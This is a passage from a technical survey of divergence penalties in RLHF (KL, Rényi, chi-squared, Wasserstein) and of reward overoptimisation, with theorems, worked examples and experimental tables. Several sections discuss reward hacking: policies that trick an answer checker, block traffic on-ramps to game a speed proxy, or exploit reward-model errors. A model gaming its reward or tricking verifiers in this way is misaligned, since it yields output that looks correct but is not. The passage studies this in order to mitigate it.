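At order 2 this is log(1 + 2D), and as α approaches 1 it becomes reverse KL. Repeating the Pareto calculation shows that order α protects when the exponent a is above α/(α − 1), so order 4 would protect for any a above 4/3.

Zhang and colleagues bound the growth in estimated reward when the reward is sub-Weibull, meaning its tails fall at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. When θ is below 1, these tails can be heavy enough that limiting KL doesn't limit this growth. The theorem doesn't cover Pareto tails, which are heavier still. The bound is a multiple of (Rényi divergence + constant)^(1/θ) plus another constant. The constants keep it well above zero even when the policy hasn't moved, so it rules out unlimited growth but is useless for small policy changes. The chi-squared inequality is better for those, and it applies because every sub-Weibull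 reward has finite variance.

One experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a small reward model's scores, with the size of each score raised to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and its sign kept. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes the tails of the score distribution heavy. A larger reward model's score stood in for the true reward. Under a KL penalty, this score first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model, while under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10 it rose and then levelled off. A second test, in which the policy exploited weaknesses in an actual reward model, gave the same pattern. However, all the runs used the same penalty weight (β = 1). Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, and KL is the order-1 case, so the Rényi penalties were also stricter. Their advantage may come partly from this strictness as well as from how they handle heavy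 tails.

### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random sequences could have been either light- or heavy-tailed. They also found a text that Starling scored unusually highly, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. Producing this text 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02.

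This is reassuring, but light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed errors, and the researchers could check only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Both models are also old and small by current standards. However, the policies in the theorem are only examples of what a KL penalty permits, and Kwa and colleagues note that ordinary training may well find different policies that score as highly. A developer can also rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, though a cap introduces errors if the true reward has extreme values, as trading profits do.

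The proven result for light tails is more encouraging. Suppose the estimated reward has a continuous distribution, the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Then the mean true reward at the KL optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero, so overoptimisation does not occur.

Overoptimisation does occur in practice, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because errors depend on the true reward. They give an example in which the true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages to zero at every level of true reward. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large positive error than from an excellent response. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average true reward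 as the score rises. The limit should be 1, because the better mediocre responses need a slightly smaller error to reach a given score, but with either limit the true reward stops growing. It has the same limit when the score is optimised harder under a KL penalty.

### Errors that the reference policy already makes

Catastrophic Goodhart involves responses the reference policy almost never produces, but a reward can also be wrong about common ones. Suppose a program checks answers, and on some prompt the reference policy gives an honest correct answer 8% of the time and tricks the checker 2% of the time. Both get a reward of 1, and all other responses get 0. As β falls, the KL optimum shifts nearly all its probability to these two kinds of response but keeps the reference policy's 4:1 ratio between them, so the rate of tricks rises from 2% toward 20%.

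The proportion stays at 20% because responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds at the KL optimum, a fact that *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) applies to cheating. The result extends to the other strictly convex f-divergences, because the density ratio at the optimum depends only on the estimated reward. Chi-squared, for all its severity towards rare responses, would give the same 20%. (Real networks share parameters across prompts, and as the paper's subtitle has it, this can both suppress and amplify cheating.)

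*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a limit on KL controls the probability of cheating only relative to its probability under the reference policy. In the example, the KL divergence ends up at log 10, or 2.3, so the inequality for an error of range 1 allows the probability of cheating to rise by 1.07. This sets no useful limit, because no probability can rise by more than 1.

### When the rewards are only correlated

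We can't know the variance of the error without knowing the true reward, but we can sometimes estimate how well the proxy and true rewards agree on ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the two rewards have correlation ρ > 0 under the reference policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But a policy trained on average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps never complete their journeys.

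Let g be the rise in estimated reward and g* the rise in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

g* ≥ (g − √((1 − ρ²)·2D))/ρ.

The proof applies the chi-squared inequality to the estimated reward minus ρ times the true reward, with both rewards standardised. This error has variance 1 − ρ² under the reference policy, so its mean can grow by at most √((1 − ρ²)·2D). The result suggests penalising √D, with a weight that falls as the correlation ρ rises.

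They also argue for measuring the divergence over the states a policy visits, not only over its actions. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. For a language model that writes a single response to a prompt, the two kinds of divergence are the same. They can differ for agents that act over many steps, which makes the argument more relevant now than when the paper appeared.

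The table gives each method's median true reward over five training runs at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the first two columns are in thousands.

| Penalty | Glucose | Traffic | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, untrained | −72.6 | −2.28 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −57.38 | 9.16 |
| KL over actions | −73.4 | −1.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared over actions | −74.8 | −1.29 | 16.94 |
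| KL over states and actions | −48.9 | −1.25 | – |
| Chi-squared over states and actions | −47.6 | −1.15 | – |

Measuring the divergence over states rather than actions made a large difference in the glucose environment, where neither penalty over actions beat the untrained policy. The choice between chi-squared and KL mattered much less. For the language model, the gap between them was 0.13, smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. In a pandemic simulator, the best result came from KL over states alone.

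Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reply that this guarantee is weak against the worst possible true reward. They work out the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation ρ:

g* ≥ ρ·g − √(1 − ρ²)·√(2D − g²).

The last square root is always real, because g cannot exceed √(2D). With ρ = 0.5, 2D = 1 and g = 1, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees a rise of 0.27 standard deviations and the exact bound guarantees 0.5. Both bounds are positive under the same condition, g² > (1 − ρ²)·2D, so the exact bound guarantees larger improvements, but only for the same policies.

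For a single prompt, a chi-squared penalty meets this condition as long as no probability has reached zero. Its optimum has u − 1 proportional to r − r̄, which makes g equal to √(2D), so the true reward rises by exactly ρ√(2D) standard deviations. This guarantee is the best argument for chi-squared in this comparison, because it needs only a positive correlation and finite variances. It does not carry over to multiple prompts, where part of the correlation may come from some prompts having higher rewards than others, which the policy cannot change. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such a case, where a policy could improve both rewards but their bound is never positive.

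Liu and colleagues also found a practical weakness in the original method, which uses a second network to estimate density ratios over states. That network had been trained too little, so its estimates were too small in states the reference policy never visited, and policies still visited those states. Training the second network for longer reduced this considerably. Their own method, which optimises the worst case directly, achieved better worst-case rewards than the original in their main comparison, and its true rewards were competitive. For single responses from a language model, the ratio can be calculated from the two models' probabilities without a second network.

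### How much true reward is there to gain?

A limit on the divergence costs little if the preference data could not have supported a larger improvement anyway. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate this for a simple model. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, and the data consist of M comparisons. If the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K, then for any method of using the data,

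rise in true reward ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K follows from the KL inequality, as before. The other part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best possible result is therefore the maximum of about 2pM normal variables, whose expected value grows like the square root of the logarithm of 2pM.

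If pM is 1,000, the ceiling is 3.9σ, and a thousand times more data raises it only to 5.4σ. Aouad and colleagues construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the ceiling. They recommend a KL limit of about log(pM), because a larger limit gains little and risks overoptimisation. That risk comes from outside their model, though, because their construction scores each response by its expected true reward given the data, and optimising such a score harder can't reduce the true reward on average.

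Mroueh assumes that the reward model's overestimation grows at least in proportion to the KL divergence. Under this assumption, the upper limit on the true gain is σ√(2K₁) − δK₂, where K₁ is the divergence of the policy trained on the estimated reward, K₂ is that of the policy trained on the true reward, and δ is the rate of overestimation. When K₁ and K₂ grow together, the limit rises and then falls, the same pattern that earlier experiments found.

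To test the dependence on data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt, picked the one the small model scored highest, and recorded the peak true reward across sample counts. For the smallest model, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

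A linear fit in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root specifically. It did not use human preferences or train the policy. The theory also treats responses as unrelated, whereas a reward model can learn from one response about similar ones. The theory accounts for this only through the single number p.

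## How much preference data does each penalty need?

Part of a reward model's error comes from having too few comparisons, and that part shrinks as the dataset grows. We can therefore ask how many comparisons, n, a method needs for its policy to fall short of a given standard by at most ε.

The amount of preference data needed depends on how the trained policy π̂ is judged. Some theorems guarantee that its mean true reward comes within ε of that of any comparison policy π_c that the data represent well. Others judge it by the penalised objective, E_π[r*] − β·D(π || π_ref), which treats distance from the reference policy as undesirable in itself. They guarantee that π̂ scores within ε of π*, the best policy under that objective. The data needed usually grow like 1/ε² for true reward and like 1/ε for the penalised objective, so cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as much data for the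 former and 10 times as much for the latter. These rates don't conflict, because ε bounds a different loss in each case.

### What the data cover

If the reference policy generated the responses in the dataset, the data say little about responses it rarely produces. The coverage coefficient measures how much this matters for a given policy:

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = E_ref[u²] = 1 + 2D,

where u is the density ratio and D is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The reference policy itself has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives a response of reference probability 1% has a coefficient of 100, and best-of-100 sampling has about 50. If 10% of the reference policy's answers are good, then the same policy with its bad answers removed has a coefficient of 10.

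A method has a single-policy guarantee if the amount of data it needs to match π_c grows only with C(π_c). Such a method can't end up much worse than the reference policy, because the reference policy's coefficient is 1. An all-policy guarantee depends on the largest coefficient of any policy the model can represent. This guarantees almost nothing for a language model, because one of those policies always outputs a string of gibberish that the reference policy produces with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. According to Huang and colleagues, DPO and ordinary RLHF have only all-policy guarantees.

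### χPO

To get a single-policy guarantee, Huang and colleagues propose χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), which changes one line of DPO. Its loss on a preference pair is

−log σ( clip[ β·φ(u_w) − β·φ(u_l) ] ), with φ(u) = u + log u,

where u_w and u_l are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Clipping keeps the difference between −2R and 2R when rewards lie between 0 and R. This is the link for chi-squared plus KL, in which the KL part only keeps every probability above zero. Its weight can be any positive number up to 1 without changing the guarantee, and with a separate reward model, chi-squared alone is enough.

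The theorem assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, with R at least 1, and that both responses in a pair are independent samples from the reference policy. The set Π of policies the model can represent must be finite and must include the best policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty. Differences in implied reward must never exceed some number V. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in true reward against every π_c at once is at most a constant times

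V·e^(2R)·√(C(π_c)·L/n) + β·C(π_c) + V²·e^(4R)·L/(βn), where L = log(|Π|/δ).

The middle term is the error from restraining the policy, and the last term is the error from overoptimisation. With the best β for a given π_c, the whole bound is about the same size as the first term, so the data needed are proportional to C(π_c)/ε².

The proof uses the fact that chi-squared measures how well a reward's accuracy carries over from the reference policy to another policy. Let s² be the mean squared error of the implied reward differences on pairs from the reference policy. Maximum likelihood makes s² shrink like 1/n. If one response in the pair comes from π instead, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the mean absolute error to s·√C(π).

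This alone limits the shortfall to s·√C(π_c) + s·√C(π̂). The second term is the problem, because training may have pushed π̂ towards responses the data don't cover. But χPO's policy is always the exact optimum of the penalised objective for its own implied reward. So π_c can't beat it on that objective, and the proof can set the penalty β·D(π̂) against the error. Since √C is at most 1 + √(2D), what remains is at most

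s + s·√(2D) − β·D ≤ s + s²/(2β),

however large D is.

A KL penalty doesn't cancel the error in this way. In the earlier example of moving 1% of the probability onto a one-in-a-billion set, the coverage coefficient is about 100,000, so the error could reach 316 times s. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty for that move is only 0.015, while the chi-squared penalty is 5,000. Similarly, when R/β is 10, the mixed penalty caps the density ratio at about 11, while KL caps it at about 22,026.

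### An example in which DPO fails

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses and n preference pairs. The reference policy gives a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The true rewards are ½ for a₀, 1 for a₁ and 0 for the other two. The only other candidate reward function swaps the rewards of a₁ and a₂.

For large n, about 14% of datasets contain neither a₁ nor a₂. The two candidates then fit the data equally well, and the method may choose the wrong one. Nobody could find a₁ from such data, but a policy that always gives a₀ has a coverage coefficient of only 2, so a good method should come close to its reward of ½. For n = 1,000 and the wrong choice of reward, the optimal policies fall short of ½ by these amounts:

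| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.478 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.022 |
| 0.145 | 0.030 | 0.063 |
| 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.105 |

At β = 0.05, DPO produces the worthless response a₂ 96% of the time, compared with 0.5% for χPO. DPO also makes a₀ and a₃, the only responses in the dataset, less likely than they were before training. Another reason DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, then, is that the model extrapolates a high reward to a response outside the dataset.

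The table also shows that with a carefully chosen β of 1/log n, or about 0.145, DPO's shortfall is roughly 1/√n, the same rate that the theorem guarantees for χPO. To show that no β works, the paper adds a second prompt in an appendix, where a₀ has a small reward ζ and the other responses have none. A large β fails on this prompt because the policy barely changes in response to so small an advantage, and a small β fails on the original prompt as before. DPO's shortfall is then at least of order 1/log n for every β, and adding a supervised loss, a popular remedy, doesn't help.

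The difference between 1/log n and 1/√n becomes large only with a lot of data. With a million pairs and ζ = 1/(2 log n), DPO's best average shortfall over the two prompts is about 0.007, while χPO's is about 0.00006 with β = 0.001.

### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs, with standard errors.

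| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO collapses at β = 0.005, and χPO clearly tolerates a small β and long training much better. But at the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one training pass, the two are indistinguishable. χPO's mixed penalty also adds a term to the KL penalty, so χPO is stricter than DPO at any given β. The paper claims robustness over two orders of magnitude in β, but the table covers only one. Tolerance of a bad β is still useful to a developer who can't tune it carefully, even if the best attainable quality is no higher.

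### Limits of the guarantee

The factor e^(2R) in the bound becomes a factor of e^(4R) in the amount of data needed, which is about 55 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 5. This factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model, so changing the penalty would not remove it. When one response's reward is 5 higher than another's, the lower-reward response wins only 0.7% of comparisons, so a dataset contains very little information about the exact size of the gap.

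The best β depends on C(π_c), which the developer doesn't know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n doesn't require knowing it, but the bound then grows with C(π_c) instead of its square root. When C(π_c) is 100, this makes the bound ten times larger. In some settings, a single β gives the better bound for all comparison policies at once, but Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that β from data.

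The size of the policy class is a bigger obstacle to estimating the error from the bound. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(16 billion) policies, so log |Π| could be about 11 billion, far more than the number of comparisons in any preference dataset. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales with coverage than for predicting how large the error will be.

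The single-policy guarantee also requires that preferences come from a reward. People's choices can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The natural goal is then a policy that no other policy beats. Huang and colleagues prove that no method has a single-policy guarantee for this goal, even if the true preferences are known to be one of two possibilities and some unbeaten policy has density ratios of at most 2.

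For example, suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C, so the data contains no comparisons with C. Labellers are evenly split between A and B. Suppose also that either A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B, or the same holds with A and B exchanged. "Always A" is unbeaten in the first case and "always B" in the second, but we can't tell from the data which case holds, however many comparisons there are. The policy with the best worst case gives each response a third of the time, and some rival still beats it 58% of the time. This can't happen under the Bradley-Terry model, because an even split between A and B means that they do equally well against C.

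An iterative version of χPO, which trains the policy against itself, does have a guarantee for general preferences. The guarantee requires a stronger kind of coverage, in which at least one of the strongest rivals to the final policy, or a rival nearly as strong, is well covered.

### Why the penalised objective is easier to learn

Under the usual KL penalty, a policy π falls short of the optimal policy π* on the regularized objective by exactly β·KL(π || π*). This shortfall has zero slope at π = π*, so a small error in the reward shifts the policy in proportion to the error but produces a shortfall proportional to the error's square. With n preference comparisons, the squared error shrinks like 1/n, and so does the shortfall.

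The same holds for other smooth f-divergences. Let e(y) be the error in the reward of response y, and assume that the errors are small and that the optimum gives every response some probability. Expanding the objective around its optimum gives

shortfall ≈ (1/(2β))·Σ_y w(y)·(e(y) − ē)², with w(y) = π_ref(y)/f''(u(y)),

where ē is the average error weighted by w. The penalties differ in where they put the weight:

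| Penalty | f''(u) | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 | π_ref |
| Chi-squared + KL | 1 + 1/u | π*/(1 + u) |
| Reverse KL | 1/u | π* |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1/(u(1 + u)) | π*·(1 + u) |
| Forward KL | 1/u² | π*·u |

A chi-squared penalty weights an error on a response by how often the reference policy produces that response, which is also how often it appears in the data. Reverse KL weights the error by how often the optimal policy produces the response, so the data have to cover the responses that policy produces. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon put even more weight on responses that are much more common under the optimal policy than under the reference policy.

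We can split the third response in the earlier three-response example into two, each with a reference probability of 0.005 and a reward of 4. If the reward model gets one of these two rewards wrong by a very small amount e, then with β = 1 and generators of equal curvature at u = 1, the shortfall is e²/2 times a factor that depends on the penalty: 0.005 for chi-squared, 0.009 for chi-squared plus KL, 0.14 for reverse KL, 8.9 for Jensen-Shannon and 13.9 for forward KL. The shortfall under forward KL is about 2,800 times the shortfall under chi-squared.

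### Learning from a fixed dataset

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove theorems about this difference between penalties in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. Their main results use noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons, and an appendix extends the analysis to comparisons. N is the effective number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct.

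For reverse KL, they show that about K·log N/(βε) samples are enough. K measures how poorly the reference policy covers the optimal policy π*, and it is large if two candidate reward functions can agree closely on the reference policy's responses but differ on those of π*. Earlier work either assumed coverage of all policies to get a rate of 1/ε, or assumed only single-policy coverage and got 1/ε². The new method is pessimistic, meaning that it lowers each estimated reward by a margin for uncertainty before computing the policy. It therefore rarely overrates a response, which allows the proof to use coverage of π* alone in place of coverage of intermediate policies.

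They also prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable for KL. In the worst case, every method needs a number of samples proportional to the largest density ratio of π*. This ratio differs from K, and either can be much larger than the other, so a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds.

For a strongly convex generator, one whose second derivative f'' is always at least some α > 0, about log N/(αβε) samples are enough, with no condition on coverage. The method fits the reward by least squares and computes the optimal policy for that reward, without pessimism. The formula for w suggests why this works, since the lower bound on f'' means that no error gets more than 1/α times its weight in the data.

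Chi-squared meets this condition with α = 1, as does chi-squared plus KL. Reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and forward KL fail it because their second derivatives fall to zero as u grows. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Jensen-Shannon or forward KL, although either might have a weaker guarantee of its own, as reverse KL does.

Simulations agree with the theory. Zhao and colleagues collected data with three reference policies of different coverage in a problem with 100 possible actions. The shortfalls from the three datasets remained different under KL as the samples grew, but were nearly the same under chi-squared.

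### Learning from fresh comparisons

In online training, the policy generates new pairs for labellers to compare as it learns. These pairs can cover the responses it has begun to favour, so theorems about online training don't require a fixed dataset with good coverage. They usually bound regret, the sum of the policy's shortfalls over T rounds. If regret grows like log T, the average shortfall falls like (log T)/T.

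Wu and colleagues prove such a bound for a broad class of f-divergences. Their proof requires the reward to belong to a known finite class and the divergence to meet the condition of the f-DPO theorem, which keeps every probability above zero. Reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and chi-squared plus KL meet that condition, but chi-squared alone and total variation do not. Chi-squared alone therefore meets only the offline condition, while forward KL and Jensen-Shannon meet only the online one.

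Their algorithm is optimistic: it raises the estimated reward of uncertain responses so that the policy tries them. The regret is at most a constant times

(1/β)·M·d·log(N·T/δ),

where N is now the number of reward functions in the class and d measures how many surprises the class can still produce after the data seen so far. The headline rate treats d as fixed. If rewards are linear in some features, d itself grows like log T, which makes the bound (log T)².

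The divergence enters through M, the largest value of 1/(u·f''(u)), which is 1 for reverse KL. For forward KL, M is the largest density ratio that any candidate reward could lead to, and for Jensen-Shannon it is that ratio plus one.

These ratios can be enormous. Suppose β = 0.1, and one candidate reward function scores a response 1 higher than all others, though the reference policy gives that response a probability of only one in a billion. The optimal policy under forward KL then gives it a probability of 90%, so M is 900 million. Under Jensen-Shannon, M is about a billion. The growth with T is logarithmic for every penalty in the class, but with constants this large the bound is uninformative for any realistic number of comparisons.

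Wu and colleagues also propose sampling responses roughly in proportion to w(y), mixed with samples tilted towards high and low estimated rewards. This gathers data where errors would do the most harm. In simulations with ten possible actions, this method did better than the optimistic algorithm, and sampling from the current best policy was also competitive.

In the same simulations, shortfalls were smaller for chi-squared plus KL, and for the sum of forward and reverse KL, than for reverse KL alone. That matches the constants, since M is below 1 for both mixtures. But at u = 1 the two mixtures' generators have three times and twice the curvature of reverse KL, respectively. Both penalties are therefore stricter at the same β, which leaves less to learn. The simulations didn't include forward KL or Jensen-Shannon, the penalties with the worrying constants.

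### Preferences that form cycles

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, ask whether fast rates survive without the Bradley-Terry model. They describe each response by a vector φ of d known features and assume that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = μ(φ₁ᵀ Θ φ₂),

where μ is an S-shaped function such as σ, and Θ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when transposed. Exchanging the responses then turns a probability p into 1 − p, but nothing prevents cycles. The goal is a policy that no rival beats when both sides pay a penalty, and the shortfall X is the margin by which the strongest rival wins.

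The proof works for any strongly convex penalty and does not use KL's exponential formula. Let s be the error in Θ. Up to constants, this error adds to X at most s times the distance between the policy and its strongest rival, plus s². Strong convexity limits that distance to a multiple of √X, because a rival far from the policy would have to beat it by a large margin. This gives X ≤ a·s·√X + b·s² for some constants a and b, so X is at most a constant multiple of s².

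A simple algorithm that always plays the best policy for the current estimate against an exploring opponent has regret that grows like (log T)². This requires an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. The regret bound is proportional to d⁴/(β·c), where c measures how much responses vary in the direction where they vary least, and can't exceed 1/d. With d = 100 features, d⁴/c is at least 10 billion. A second algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. It uses a simpler structure in Θ to avoid the explicit powers of d, but its regret grows like √T.

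Here, the penalty must be strongly convex as a function of the whole policy, with distance measured by the sum of absolute differences in probability. This condition is weaker than requiring a strongly convex generator, and reverse KL meets it. Lee and colleagues list general f-divergences among the penalties their result covers, but that is too broad because total variation isn't strongly convex in either sense. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon qualify if the set of responses is finite, but their degree of strong convexity can be about as small as the probabilities of the rarest responses. The regret bound is inversely proportional to that degree, so its constant is again astronomically large for a language model.

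| Penalty | Offline, no coverage condition | Online, Bradley-Terry | Online, bilinear preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chi-squared + KL | Yes | Yes, M < 1 | Yes |
| Reverse KL | No, needs coverage of π* | Yes, M = 1 | Yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | No | Yes, M can be huge | Only with a huge constant |
| Forward KL | No | Yes, M can be huge | Only with a huge constant |
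| Total variation | No | No | No |

### Reaching a poor optimum quickly

As β grows, the optimum of every penalised objective in the table approaches the reference policy, so a method that ignores the data and returns the reference policy has almost no shortfall. The offline bounds also shrink, in proportion to 1/β, so a stricter penalty always seems to need less data.

At moderate values of β, the optimum can still be a policy nobody would choose, like the earlier KL optimum that gives the more popular of two responses only a 27% probability. A theorem with a rate of 1/ε ensures that training finds this policy quickly. The theorem also can't be used to compare penalties, because each penalty has its own objective and optimum. For example, a shortfall of 0.01 under chi-squared and one of 0.02 under forward KL do not show which policy people would prefer.

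One can convert a result about the penalised objective into one about true reward. If π̂ is within ε/2 of the penalised optimum, its true reward is at most ε/2 + β·D(π_c || π_ref) below that of π_c. To keep the total below ε, β must be no larger than ε/(2D). Putting this β into the chi-squared bound of log N/(βε), with ε/2 in place of ε, gives

n ≈ 4·D(π_c || π_ref)·log N/ε².

The fast rate no longer holds, and the bound now depends on coverage through D, although the theorem appeared to avoid that dependence. χPO has the same dependence on ε and coverage.

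The conversion works less well for reverse KL, because the data must cover π*, and π* moves further from the reference policy as β falls. In the four-response example, matching a₀ to within 0.05 with this conversion requires β of about 0.036. At that β and n = 1,000, the KL optimum for the true reward gives a₁ 99.9% of the time. Its coverage coefficient is about 2,000, compared with 2 for the policy the developer wanted to match.

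## What changes when the penalty is a Wasserstein distance?

An f-divergence treats a switch to a paraphrase the same as a switch to an unrelated response of the same probability. A Wasserstein distance also depends on a cost c(y, y′) for turning response y into response y′. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reference policy that calls a picture of a small cat a "cat". With a suitable cost, a policy that says "kitten" is closer to the reference than one that says "table".

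### The optimal policy

The distance W_c(π, π_ref) is the smallest total cost, Σ Γ(y, y′)·c(y, y′), of any transport plan Γ that turns π_ref into π. Γ(y, y′) is the probability moved from y to y′, and probability that stays at y has zero cost, so c(y, y) = 0. For each y, the amounts Γ(y, y′) sum over y′ to π_ref(y), and for each y′, they sum over y to π(y′).

The objective is now E_π[r] − β·W_c(π, π_ref). Because π(y′) is the total amount arriving at y′, we can write the expected reward as a sum over the plan too. Choosing the policy and the plan together then means maximising

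Σ Γ(y, y′)·(r(y′) − β·c(y, y′)).

The only remaining constraint is that the probability sent from each reference response y must total π_ref(y), so we can solve the problem separately for each y. The optimal plan sends all of that probability to the response y′ with the highest r(y′) − β·c(y, y′), which may be y itself. If several responses tie, any split among them is optimal.

*Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) proves this result for general reinforcement learning, where the distance limits how far each new policy moves from the previous one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) includes the same calculation for an adversary that moves data points to increase a loss.

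In the earlier three-response example, responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards 0, 1 and 4. Suppose A and B are 0.5 apart, and C is 5 away from both. With β = 1, each unit of probability starting at A yields a net reward of 0 if it stays, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it moves to B, and 4 − 5 = −1 if it moves to C, so all of it moves to B. The probability starting at B and C stays where it is, so the optimum is (0, 0.99, 0.01).

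If C were only 2.5 away, moving to C would be worth 1.5 from either A or B, more than any alternative, so all the probability would move there. At a distance of 3.2, A's probability would move to C and B's would stay, giving (0, 0.09, 0.91). The rewards, β and the reference policy are the same in all three cases.

Changing β also produces jumps. With C at a distance of 5, the optimum takes only four values:

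| β | Optimum |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) |
| 0.67 to 2 | (0, 0.99, 0.01) |
| 0.6 to 0.67 | (0, 0.09, 0.91) |
| Below 0.6 | (0, 0, 1) |

If the cost obeys the triangle inequality, a response keeps its probability only when no other response's reward exceeds its own by more than β times the distance between them. A Wasserstein penalty therefore doesn't preserve the reference policy's support, and can eliminate even a response that the reference policy gives 90% of the time. When all distinct responses are a distance of 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance, and this rule becomes the one derived earlier for that penalty.

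### Rare responses and small edits

The rule does not depend on the reference probability of the destination. Moving 1% of the probability by a distance of 5 adds 0.05β to the penalty, whether the reference policy produces the destination once in a hundred samples or never.

A Wasserstein penalty is useful when the better response is a rare paraphrase. Suppose the reference policy always gives one of two wordings, and gives the politer one only once in a million samples. Switching entirely to the politer wording incurs a reverse-KL penalty of 13.8β, but a Wasserstein penalty of only 0.1β if the two wordings are 0.1 apart.

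But the same property makes some errors in the reward much more harmful. Suppose a reward model gives an extra 1 to any response that ends with a meaningless phrase, which the reference policy adds once in a million samples. With β = 1, the reverse-KL optimum adds it about 2.7 times in a million. If adding the phrase moves a response a distance of only 0.1, the Wasserstein optimum adds it every time. The earlier bound on reward errors, L·W, still holds, but with L = 10.

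Gibbs and Su proved a more general comparison, which *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) restates. On a finite set, the Wasserstein distance is at least the total variation distance times the smallest distance between two different points, and at most the total variation distance times the largest. So if no two responses are more than 5 apart, the penalty for moving 1% of the probability is at most 0.05β.

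Because the optimal policy changes only in jumps, small errors in the rewards can leave it unchanged. In the original example with β = 1, A's best destination beats the runner-up by 0.5, and the margins for B and C are larger. The optimal policy therefore stays the same if each reward is off by less than 0.25, whereas under KL any error in the reward differences changes it. Song and colleagues give this explanation for a result on Chain, a small navigation task. Their Wasserstein method did better than the equivalent KL method when they estimated the value of actions from 100 or 250 samples, but KL did slightly better with 1,000 samples.

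### Why there is no simple Wasserstein DPO

DPO works because the KL-optimal policy determines the difference between any two responses' rewards, which the Wasserstein-optimal policy usually doesn't. In the example, if A has a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, the policy (0, 0.99, 0.01) is optimal whenever C's reward is between −4 and 5.5. The probability that people prefer C to B could then be anywhere from 0.7% to 98.9%, and no formula based on the policy's density ratios can recover it.

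### Smoothing the distance

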